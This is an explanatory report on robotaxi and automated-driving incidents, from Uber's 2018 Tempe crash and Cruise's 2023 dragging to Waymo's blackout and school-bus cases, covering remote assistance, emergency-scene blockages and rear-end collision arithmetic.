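In 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, even though a trained employee was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign blame, reconstructed the crash to fractions of a second. Later investigations concern cars with nobody on board, where any help had to come from remote staff in another state.

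### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, a Volvo with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road. A woman was pushing a bicycle across it at a spot with no crosswalk. The timeline below combines the ADS log with video of the operator, both from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

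| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; ADS classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
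| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The ADS detected the woman in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her movement. It then treated her as stationary, or as a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the next lane. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

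Uber also chose the one-second pause, because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake hard for no reason. During the pause, the ADS checked the hazard or the operator took over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's braking limit, it would not brake hard even to soften the impact, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

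The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The distances support this. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. If the operator had noticed the pedestrian then and taken the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow drivers to react, the car would have travelled 50 metres before braking. Braking at 0.92 g, which police thought it could achieve on that road, it would have stopped in another 22 metres, with about two metres to spare.

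A remote employee would have had a harder task. If the reaction time had been the same but latency had added half a second, the car would still have been doing about 27 mph when it reached her. The employee might also have seen her too late to react, because she appears in the video from the car's forward cameras only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the site at night found that people could see considerably farther than the video suggests, so in this case the person in the car had an advantage over anyone watching a screen, although a better camera would have helped.

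She didn't use it. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which is close to the average in the takeover experiments. She could respond to an alert, but the alert before the crash came a fifth of a second before impact.

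The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, so she had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" and blamed Uber for doing too little about it. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators looking at their phones.

The car already had another backup, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's ADS was on, because the two radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been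 worse. Even so, a separate automatic brake looks like a better backup for an imminent collision than a person who has to stay alert for hours.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had no operator or passengers on board, and nobody was watching it continuously. Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona, about 700 to 800 miles away.

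Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. A pedestrian crossed against the signal, passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and knocked her into the Cruise car's path.

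The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had started braking at that moment, but no remote employee could have reacted so fast. An attentive employee could have prevented the collision by ordering a stop 4.7 seconds before it, when she stopped in the Nissan's lane. To do so, the employee would have needed to foresee the danger from a pedestrian standing in another lane. Exponent thought that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation.

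The car then stopped and moved off again.

| Seconds after the car hit her | Cruise car | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact | Not connected |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Not connected |
| 1.78 | Comes to a stop | No connection recorded yet |
| 1.83 | Starts to pull over, dragging her | No connection recorded yet |
| Within 5 | Still pulling over | Connect to the car's video and sound |
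| 5.8 | Begins to slow because a wheel is slipping | Connected |
| 8.8 | Stops for good, 20 feet farther on | Connected |

The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, too briefly for remote staff in Arizona to have kept it from moving again. It was already dragging the woman by the time they had pictures and sound.

It is less clear how much the remote staff understood. Quinn Emanuel recorded an account that staff saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could hear bumps, and that the car was already pulling over. Koopman infers that they knew about the dragging almost at once, but Fortune (2024) reported that the internal investigation couldn't settle exactly what they saw. They could have watched the car move without realising that someone was underneath. There is no indication that Cruise spoke to the contractors about it until weeks later, when their memories may have been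 less reliable.

Even if Cruise's staff had understood immediately, they could have done little. Suppose an employee connected after five seconds, took 2.5 seconds to react and sent a stop command that arrived half a second later. The brakes would have come on eight seconds after the impact, less than a second before the car stopped anyway. But an employee already watching could have ended the dragging after about two seconds instead of seven. Both scenarios assume staff could order a moving car to stop, which Koopman doesn't establish.

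A remote stop might have mattered more if the wheel hadn't slipped. The slip triggered a fault mode that slowed the car, although the car still hadn't recognised that it was dragging a person. Without the slip, it could have gone on for as much as 100 feet, and a remote stop command after eight seconds could have spared her part of that distance.

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Carrier Management's (2024) summary of Exponent's explanation, it did this instead of making an emergency stop because it had failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and miscalculated its own position. A remote employee could have helped locate her, since the side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software moved the car without a human check.

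Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves. But a stationary car can itself be a hazard, and Cruise had already faced criticism for blocking traffic. On a 25 mph street, a wait of ten or twenty seconds seems justified to check whether someone is under the wheels. On a freeway, the risk of being hit from behind is greater, so the right wait may be shorter. In either case, the car should probably stay put by default when the ADS has lost track of a person it has just hit.

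The remote staff were more useful once the car had stopped for good. Emergency crews arrived after about eight minutes and used the car's audio link to ask the staff not to move it. But a bystander had made the 911 call, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted the emergency services. Cruise also first graded the crash as minor, and more than six hours passed before anyone in its crisis team's chat stated plainly that the car had pulled forward with the woman beneath it.

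Both reports come from firms that Cruise hired, and Exponent's is heavily redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. The second-by-second data are probably sound, since they reflect poorly on Cruise. The account of what the contractors saw rests on weaker evidence.

Waymo responded differently from Cruise after its car struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had already walked to the side of the road with minor injuries, so the agent didn't have to deal with someone trapped under the car. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the car waited in its lane.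 Waymo had told Senator Markey that its cars pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed the collision, which is uncomfortably close to what Cruise's car did.

### Waymo and the school bus in Austin, 2026

In the Austin case, the ADS stopped as it should, sent a request for help and had time to wait for an answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo Jaguar approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

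The Jaguar sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi replied "No", and the Jaguar then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It was one of six vehicles that passed the bus illegally, with four before it and one after. There was no crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, doesn't explain the agent's answer, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

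The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had received an outdated picture because of high latency. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, whereas the licence issue concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines. The bus and the Jaguar were both stationary, so a picture a quarter of a second old would have looked much the same.

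A simpler possibility is that the agent misread the scene. Three cars passed through the lane beside the bus and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent may also have hurried, since Waymo assesses its staff partly on how quickly they handle requests. Both are guesses, and testing them would require the images the agent saw and a record of how long the agent looked at them.

The case contradicts at least the broad form of the companies' assurance that an ADS will reject unsafe advice. The Jaguar had requested a person's interpretation of the signals, and the road ahead was presumably clear, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer unless it factored in its own assessment that the signals might be active.

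Waymo could have required two agents to agree before a car that had stopped for a possible school bus drove on, or kept the car stopped until the bus moved. Either would usually have caused only a short delay. Some drivers waiting behind the cars in Austin evidently were impatient, but that is a weak reason to let one agent's "No" send a car past children boarding a bus.

Wrong answers from remote agents may also lie behind some of the other school-bus violations. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished installing a software fix a year earlier. The original defect could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping. In bus camera footage, that looks the same as a car driving on because of an agent's mistake.

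If human errors caused some of the later incidents, better recognition software would help only if the cars sent remote staff fewer questions or rejected more of their answers. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA's inquiry includes finding the causes. Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March.

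These cases don't show that Waymo's agents do more harm than good around school buses. Other agents may have answered the same question correctly hundreds of times and held back cars that would otherwise have moved. A correct answer leaves no violation for the school district to report, so only Waymo's own logs could show how correct and wrong answers compare.

### Crashes with a remote driver

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays an Electrek analysis. All five happened before the Cybercab entered public service.

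The two earliest crashes, into a fence and a barricade in Austin, were also the fastest, at 8 and 9 mph. In both, an employee in the car had asked for help. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* adds that the employee in the fence crash suffered minor injuries. Engadget reported that these employees were behind the wheel, but WIRED reported that they were in the passenger seat. If WIRED is right, they couldn't easily have braked or steered, and the crashes provide little evidence of how well a safety driver can correct a remote driver.

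The tree-stump crash mentioned earlier happened in Houston in May. The Model Y needed help getting out of a dead-end residential road. A remote operator was driving it when it "entered a grassy slope" and then hit the stump, according to Tesla's filing, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

Two more crashes followed in August. In Dallas, a Model Y had stopped between a concrete mixer lorry and a parked SUV. The operator moved it forward and hit the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, another operator was driving a car between a utility pole and a dumpster and hit the dumpster at about 1 mph. Neither car had passengers, and Tesla reported only property damage.

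Latency could have contributed to the faster crashes. But at 0.4 mph a car moves only about nine centimetres in half a second, so the Dallas operator probably misjudged the gap on the screen. People tend to call for a remote driver where gaps are small. An onboard system that stopped the car short of solid objects might have prevented most of these crashes, but the published accounts don't mention whether one was active.

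A slow collision with a dumpster is not very dangerous for a passenger. The greater risk is that an operator fails to notice a person standing close to the car, since a pedestrian is also small and may be partly outside the camera's view. None of the five crashes involved a pedestrian, but they suggest that operators should have a clear view of every side of the car before they move it, even by a metre.

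The data could include other crashes of this kind. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla coded as remote operation, so anyone searching by category would have missed the two before it. A public copy of the January barricade report to NHTSA still lists the ADS as "Verified Engaged", although the narrative describes a teleoperator taking control while the car was stopped. The narratives were the only way to identify the driver, and Tesla kept them confidential until the spring of 2026.

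AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article produced with AI and then edited, counts four Cybercab crashes in Tesla's driverless service, all at 5 mph or less. In one, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a car park, crossed a sidewalk at 3 mph and dropped off the kerb. The passenger may have had time to press the stop button, but the article doesn't mention whether they did. Nor does it mention a remote operator in any of the four crashes.

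Tesla had filed 36 robotaxi reports when Electrek counted the five remote-driving crashes, so remote operators were driving in about 14% of them. That share doesn't measure how often remote driving leads to a crash. It would rise if other drivers hit fewer stationary Teslas, because such collisions account for many of the other reports, as EVwire found in the first 17 narratives. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of times operators took control, which Tesla doesn't publish. Five crashes in 500 remote drives would be a good reason to stop the practice until Tesla had fixed the cause, but five in 50,000, at walking pace, might be acceptable for clearing blocked roads.

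## Stranded vehicles and emergency scenes

Stopping when its software is uncertain usually keeps a robotaxi from hitting anything, but the stopped car may block an ambulance. By August 2023 the San Francisco Fire Department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Some cars had stopped on the route to an emergency or across the entrance to a fire station, and others had driven into the middle of an operation. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* describes fire engines that had to detour because a car blocked a narrow road, and crews who had to work around cars while positioning hoses and ladders.

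Under SAE's definition, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in a traffic lane. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for such stops. He also writes that a car is arguably only Level 3 if it pauses in a busy lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. That is debatable, since a Level 3 car hands the driving to a person, while a Waymo agent only answers a question. But his practical point holds either way, because other people have to deal with the stopped car.

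Delays often do little harm. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that a one-minute delay probably would not have mattered for one badly injured crash victim. Some delays last much longer, though.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits at the junction until someone answers.

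In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. Some later accounts misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest.

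Waymo warned that the total includes cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stationary vehicle. The caveat seems fair, and nobody has a comparable count for human drivers that evening. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) also reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

The city's account comes from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city received reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get past dark signals to reach a parking space.

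Three of the incidents held up the fire department:

- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters had to spend time moving it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the company at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.
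- A Waymo fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire unit was trying to reach a building fire. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The backlog probably explains much of what happened in the evening, but it can't explain the car at the substation, which was already in the way more than two and a half hours before requests began to pile up. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March, Waymo also blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow hotline answers, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. If so, the cars' requests delayed calls in which dispatchers could have told Waymo which cars to move first.

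Mobile networks also failed in places, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that cars had lost contact with remote staff. Some may have, but requests piled up at Waymo, so many of the cars must have still been connected while the staff could not keep up. The same thing happens in the earlier example of 1,000 cars and 70 agents, although Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

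Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. In that case, answering requests in the order they arrive may achieve little, because even if an agent clears the fourth car in a line to proceed, it can't move until someone has dealt with the first.

Waymo and the city also disagree on how often emergency crews had to move a car. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city found at least four and thinks its records undercount them.

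### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer confirmation requests. At the hearing, it described more training for its hotline dispatchers and a way of sorting problems by urgency.

Marking the blackout is probably the most useful of these changes, because it lets more cars cross dark junctions without waiting for an agent's confirmation. The drawback is that Waymo introduced the confirmation as a safeguard. The 7,000 successful crossings make the change look reasonable, though Waymo hasn't published how many of them involved help from an agent.

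KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Sam Cooper, Waymo's incident-response manager, told the hearing the company had improved its ability to add staff in a major incident, but couldn't say how many people it had hired for this. He also wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software. The city had sent two such messages about the Grant Avenue fire, the first 11 minutes before the dispatcher's call.

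### Wuhan, fireworks and floods

A larger number of passengers may have been stuck in Wuhan, in central China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of robotaxis at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

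One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stranded on an elevated ring road with lorries passing on both sides. He called for help from the screen in the back of the car, but the calls cut off automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car cited a "network issue". The doors would open, but he thought it was too dangerous to get out. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also describes his trip and reports that videos showed other drivers running into the back of stopped robotaxis. Police reported no injuries.

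Police suspected a system failure, and Baidu gave no explanation at the time. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software, since so many cars had stopped at once. If he is right, more remote staff would not have helped, because they couldn't have connected to the cars. The cars would have needed to get to the roadside without a connection. American companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles can stop safely or pull over if they lose their connection, but a company could describe a stop in the middle of a ring road as a safe stop.

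San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show, and by the end of the evening others had stopped in traffic lanes and shuttle buses could not get through, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Several cars ran out of battery and had to be towed. Nearly every remedy discussed so far fails when the battery is flat, since neither a remote agent nor an officer at the wheel can drive the car away.

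Sam Gebler, the head of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first in a line of Waymos can't work out how to proceed, those behind it "turn into paperweights". Human drivers in the same jam might turn round or mount a kerb to let an ambulance through.

On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after heavy rain. Cars had stopped at flooded junctions, and one sat in the middle of a road telling its rider to stay inside. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) noted that the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May because one had driven into a flooded road in Texas. The fix made in that recall may have partly caused the November stops, since a car that is less likely to enter water will stop in front of it more often. Stopping is clearly better than driving in, but it leaves a car in the road. The blackout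 setting wouldn't have helped with the floods or the fireworks, so Waymo may still need enough staff for an unexpected surge.

### The letter of 8 July

Four days after the fireworks, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that falls short even though nothing in it has broken. He added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

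Morrison named no company or incident. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be the target, which is plausible given its many recent incidents and the size of its fleet. The news site TechCrunch found at least six cases up to March in which first responders physically took control of a Waymo during an emergency, according to TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. In June, an officer had to move another Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

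The best-documented case happened in Austin on 1 March, when a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer at the shooting had to spend time getting the car out of the way, and a video shows it driving into a parking garage after at least a minute. The ambulance found another route. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson for the emergency medical service, there was no significant effect on patient care.

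In another of TechCrunch's cases, highway patrol officers had turned all the traffic round, but a Waymo could not turn with it. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* reported that a remote employee phoned 911 to ask officers at the scene to drive the car away. The employee had a working connection and understood the problem, but apparently had no command that could solve it.

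Morrison wrote that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions, although press reports described his letter as an order to fix the problem by then. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's review of that summer's policy changes, points out that he set no performance standard and that the letter is not a binding rule. A week after the letter, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the problem.

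The companies said little in public. Waymo declined to comment to Axios. Later that month, when a California congressman proposed a law on coordination with emergency services, Waymo's head of federal policy, Tiffany Moore, said the company supported efforts to standardise how developers work with first responders. Her statement commits Waymo to very little and doesn't address Morrison's complaint that the vehicles fail to recognise emergency scenes.

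### Zoox and the smoke

Zoox took the more concrete step of recalling all 105 of its vehicles. But according to the company's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 7 July, the day before Morrison wrote, its safety committee had decided to file the recall. Zoox had already been discussing the problem with NHTSA for weeks.

The cause was the smoke-hidden fire scene of 20 June, where crews had not yet put out cones. According to the recall report, the vehicle backed out "under a teleguidance tactician's guidance", which suggests that the remote employee advised the vehicle but did not drive it. Firefighters then blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

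Zoox first took interim steps to keep its vehicles away from active fires, then updated their software on 15 July to improve how they detect and respond to heavy smoke. It found no similar events and no injuries. One event in a fleet of 105 is too few to estimate how often this would happen in a fleet of thousands.

The remote employee was useful because, once the vehicle had stopped among the firefighters, the employee had time to look at the scene and find a way out. The recall report doesn't include how long this took, so the vehicle could have been in the crews' way for ten seconds or ten minutes.

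### How long it takes to move a vehicle

The times below come from different kinds of records. Some measure how long a blockage lasted, and others how long one person was delayed. The case of the two cars at a traffic light comes from one driver, whose story appeared in Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*.

| Event | Time | Who got the vehicle moving |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance in San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | 40-minute delay | Unknown; dispatchers had requested a Waymo field team |
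| Fire unit on Grant Avenue, same evening | At least 10 minutes after the first call | Unknown |
| San Francisco transit vehicle, same day | 41-minute delay | Unknown |
| Ambulance in Austin, 1 March 2026 | At least 1 minute | Police officer |
| Lu's car in Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Nearly 2 hours for a 20-minute trip | The car pulled off after the emergency call system responded |
| Zoox at a fire, 20 June 2026 | Not published | The vehicle, with advice from a remote employee |
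| Waymos at the San Francisco fireworks, 4 July 2026 | Hours | Tow trucks, for several cars with flat batteries |
| Two Waymos at a traffic light | 50 minutes before the driver behind called the police | Unknown |

Missy Cummings, the engineering professor quoted earlier, says such delays in San Francisco take about 20 minutes on average to resolve, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The average probably leaves out many short stops that nobody reported. But even the one-minute delay in Austin is far longer than the three seconds an attentive remote worker needs to send a command.

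In most of these cases, someone had time to help but couldn't communicate with the car or the company, or couldn't make the car move. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo so that it calls support, but this works only if someone answers the call.

Staffing seems to have been the main limit during the power cut. At least 96% of the long stops did not require anyone to go to the car, so faster remote answers or fewer requests for help could have shortened many of them. Only about 60 cars had to be retrieved, and Waymo told KQED that its own roadside teams or tow trucks retrieved 62. Those are the cases in which a steering wheel could have saved time, if someone qualified had been nearby.

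Even then, an officer would first have needed Waymo to authorise manual mode, and the hotline was jammed that evening. An officer dealing with a converted car doesn't have to wait for a field crew, but still has to phone the company. If the cars had been Cybercabs or Zoox vehicles, police could at best have pushed them aside or waited for a crew to cross a city where many traffic lights were out.

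Occasionally there is almost no time to deal with a stopped vehicle. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing local television coverage, reported that a Waymo with two passengers stopped on rail tracks in San Diego in November just as the crossing gates came down. The passengers got out, and the empty car then reversed through the gate, breaking it and the car's rear window. A Waymo employee came later and drove the car away. Waymo wouldn't answer questions about the incident, so it is unclear whether a remote agent was involved in the decision to reverse.

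## Traffic shared with human drivers and unconnected vehicles

A robotaxi that brakes in time for a pedestrian can still be hit by a driver behind who doesn't. In July 2026, a Zoox with a passenger on board stopped in Austin for someone walking a dog into a crosswalk, and the car behind ran into the Zoox. The passenger felt "dazed" and "kind of woozy" and asked for emergency services, according to *Report 30610-15722* (2026), a public copy of the report Zoox filed with NHTSA. Police and Zoox's field crew came. When the vehicle set off again, its fender made a noise, so it pulled over and was towed away.

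A steering wheel in the Zoox would probably not have prevented the crash. The driver of the other car was best placed to do that, by braking. In *mixed traffic*, where driverless vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, the safety of a stop depends partly on people whom the robotaxi company has never trained and can't contact.

### What other road users know

Human drivers settle many small conflicts, such as who goes first at a four-way stop, with eye contact, a nod or a wave. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, and the only people a pedestrian can see in a Zoox are passengers. A pedestrian who expects a wave may stay at the kerb while the robotaxi waits for them to cross.

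Human drivers also break rules and expect others to break them. In the Austin school-bus case, five other vehicles besides the Waymo passed the bus illegally. When a robotaxi obeys the law and stops at a yellow light, it may surprise a driver behind it who expected it to hurry through and is already speeding up.

A remote stop command could surprise the driver behind even more. If a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian, that driver may have seen the pedestrian too, but if an employee stops it because of a suspected fault, the road ahead may look clear. The driver's first sign is the brake lights, which come on only when the robotaxi starts braking.

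Most of the vehicles behind a robotaxi are *unconnected vehicles*, which cannot send or receive data about their own or other vehicles' movements. When the robotaxi stops, their drivers have to see it stopping and react.

### A driver one second behind

Suppose a robotaxi and the vehicle behind it are both travelling at speed v, and the follower is h seconds behind, so the distance between them is v·h. The robotaxi brakes at the rate a_leader and covers another v²/(2a_leader) before it stops. The follower covers v·τ during its reaction time τ, and then v²/(2a_follower) while braking. It avoids the robotaxi only if

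v·h ≥ v·τ + v²/(2a_follower) − v²/(2a_leader)

If both vehicles brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the condition becomes h ≥ τ, which means the gap in seconds must be at least as long as the reaction time, whatever the speed. A driver who is one second behind a robotaxi and needs 1.5 seconds to react will therefore hit it if it brakes to a stop, while a connected vehicle that starts braking after 0.2 seconds will avoid a collision at the same gap.

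The table applies this to five following vehicles, each travelling at 45 mph and one second, or 20 metres, behind the robotaxi. Cars brake at 6 metres per second squared, as in the earlier stopping-distance table, and the lorry at 4. The robotaxi brakes at 6, except in the third row.

| Follower | Gap it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car whose driver reacts in 1.5 s | 30 m | Hits the robotaxi while going 20 mph faster |
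| Connected car that brakes after 0.2 s | 4 m | Stops with 16 m to spare |
| Car whose driver reacts in 1.5 s; robotaxi brakes at only 3 m/s² | 7 m | Never gets closer than 13 m |
| Lorry whose driver reacts in 1.5 s | 47 m | Hits the robotaxi while going 26 mph faster |
| Connected lorry that brakes after 0.2 s | 21 m | Hits the robotaxi at about 5 mph |

The formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop, so it needs a correction for the third row. When the follower brakes harder than the robotaxi, the two are closest while both are still moving, so the 7 metres is calculated for that moment.

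The connected lorry reacts almost instantly, but its brakes are weaker, so it needs 17 metres more than the robotaxi to stop from 45 mph. It would have to stay a little more than one second behind the robotaxi at that speed, and about 1.4 seconds behind at 65 mph.

Gentler braking by the robotaxi does a lot to prevent rear-end collisions. The robotaxi may have to brake hard if a collision is imminent, and doing so for a child is usually right even if the car behind then hits the robotaxi. But in a closed freeway lane with nothing close ahead, it can brake at half the rate. From 45 mph, this lengthens the stop by 34 metres, much less than the 200 metres it would travel while a remote employee spent ten seconds confirming the closure.

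A remote stop command should therefore leave the braking rate to the automated driving system (ADS), which can measure how close the next vehicle is. For a stop that isn't urgent, the ADS could also flash the hazard lights for two seconds before braking. Drivers of unconnected vehicles would understand that warning, although some might take it as a sign to overtake.

Drivers who come upon a robotaxi that has already stopped don't have the extra room that its braking distance gives to drivers following it. At 65 mph, someone who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 143 metres to stop. In Wuhan, some drivers ran into the back of Baidu's stopped robotaxis.

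### How often other vehicles run into driverless ones

The calculation shows how an abrupt stop can cause a crash, but it can't show how often this happens. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024.

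Those reports include many events that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, such as scraping the underside of a car on the way into a car park. The researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes in which a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159.

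Waymo's cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles without a human driver. Thirteen were two-vehicle crashes in which someone ran into the back of the Waymo. That is 0.26 per million miles, 40% below the rate of 0.43 for human drivers in the same areas. With so few crashes, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 65% fewer to 3% more. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers.

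Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind more than six times as often as Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front. The imbalance arises mostly because Waymo's cars so rarely rear-end others, so the ratio alone is not evidence that they brake too abruptly.

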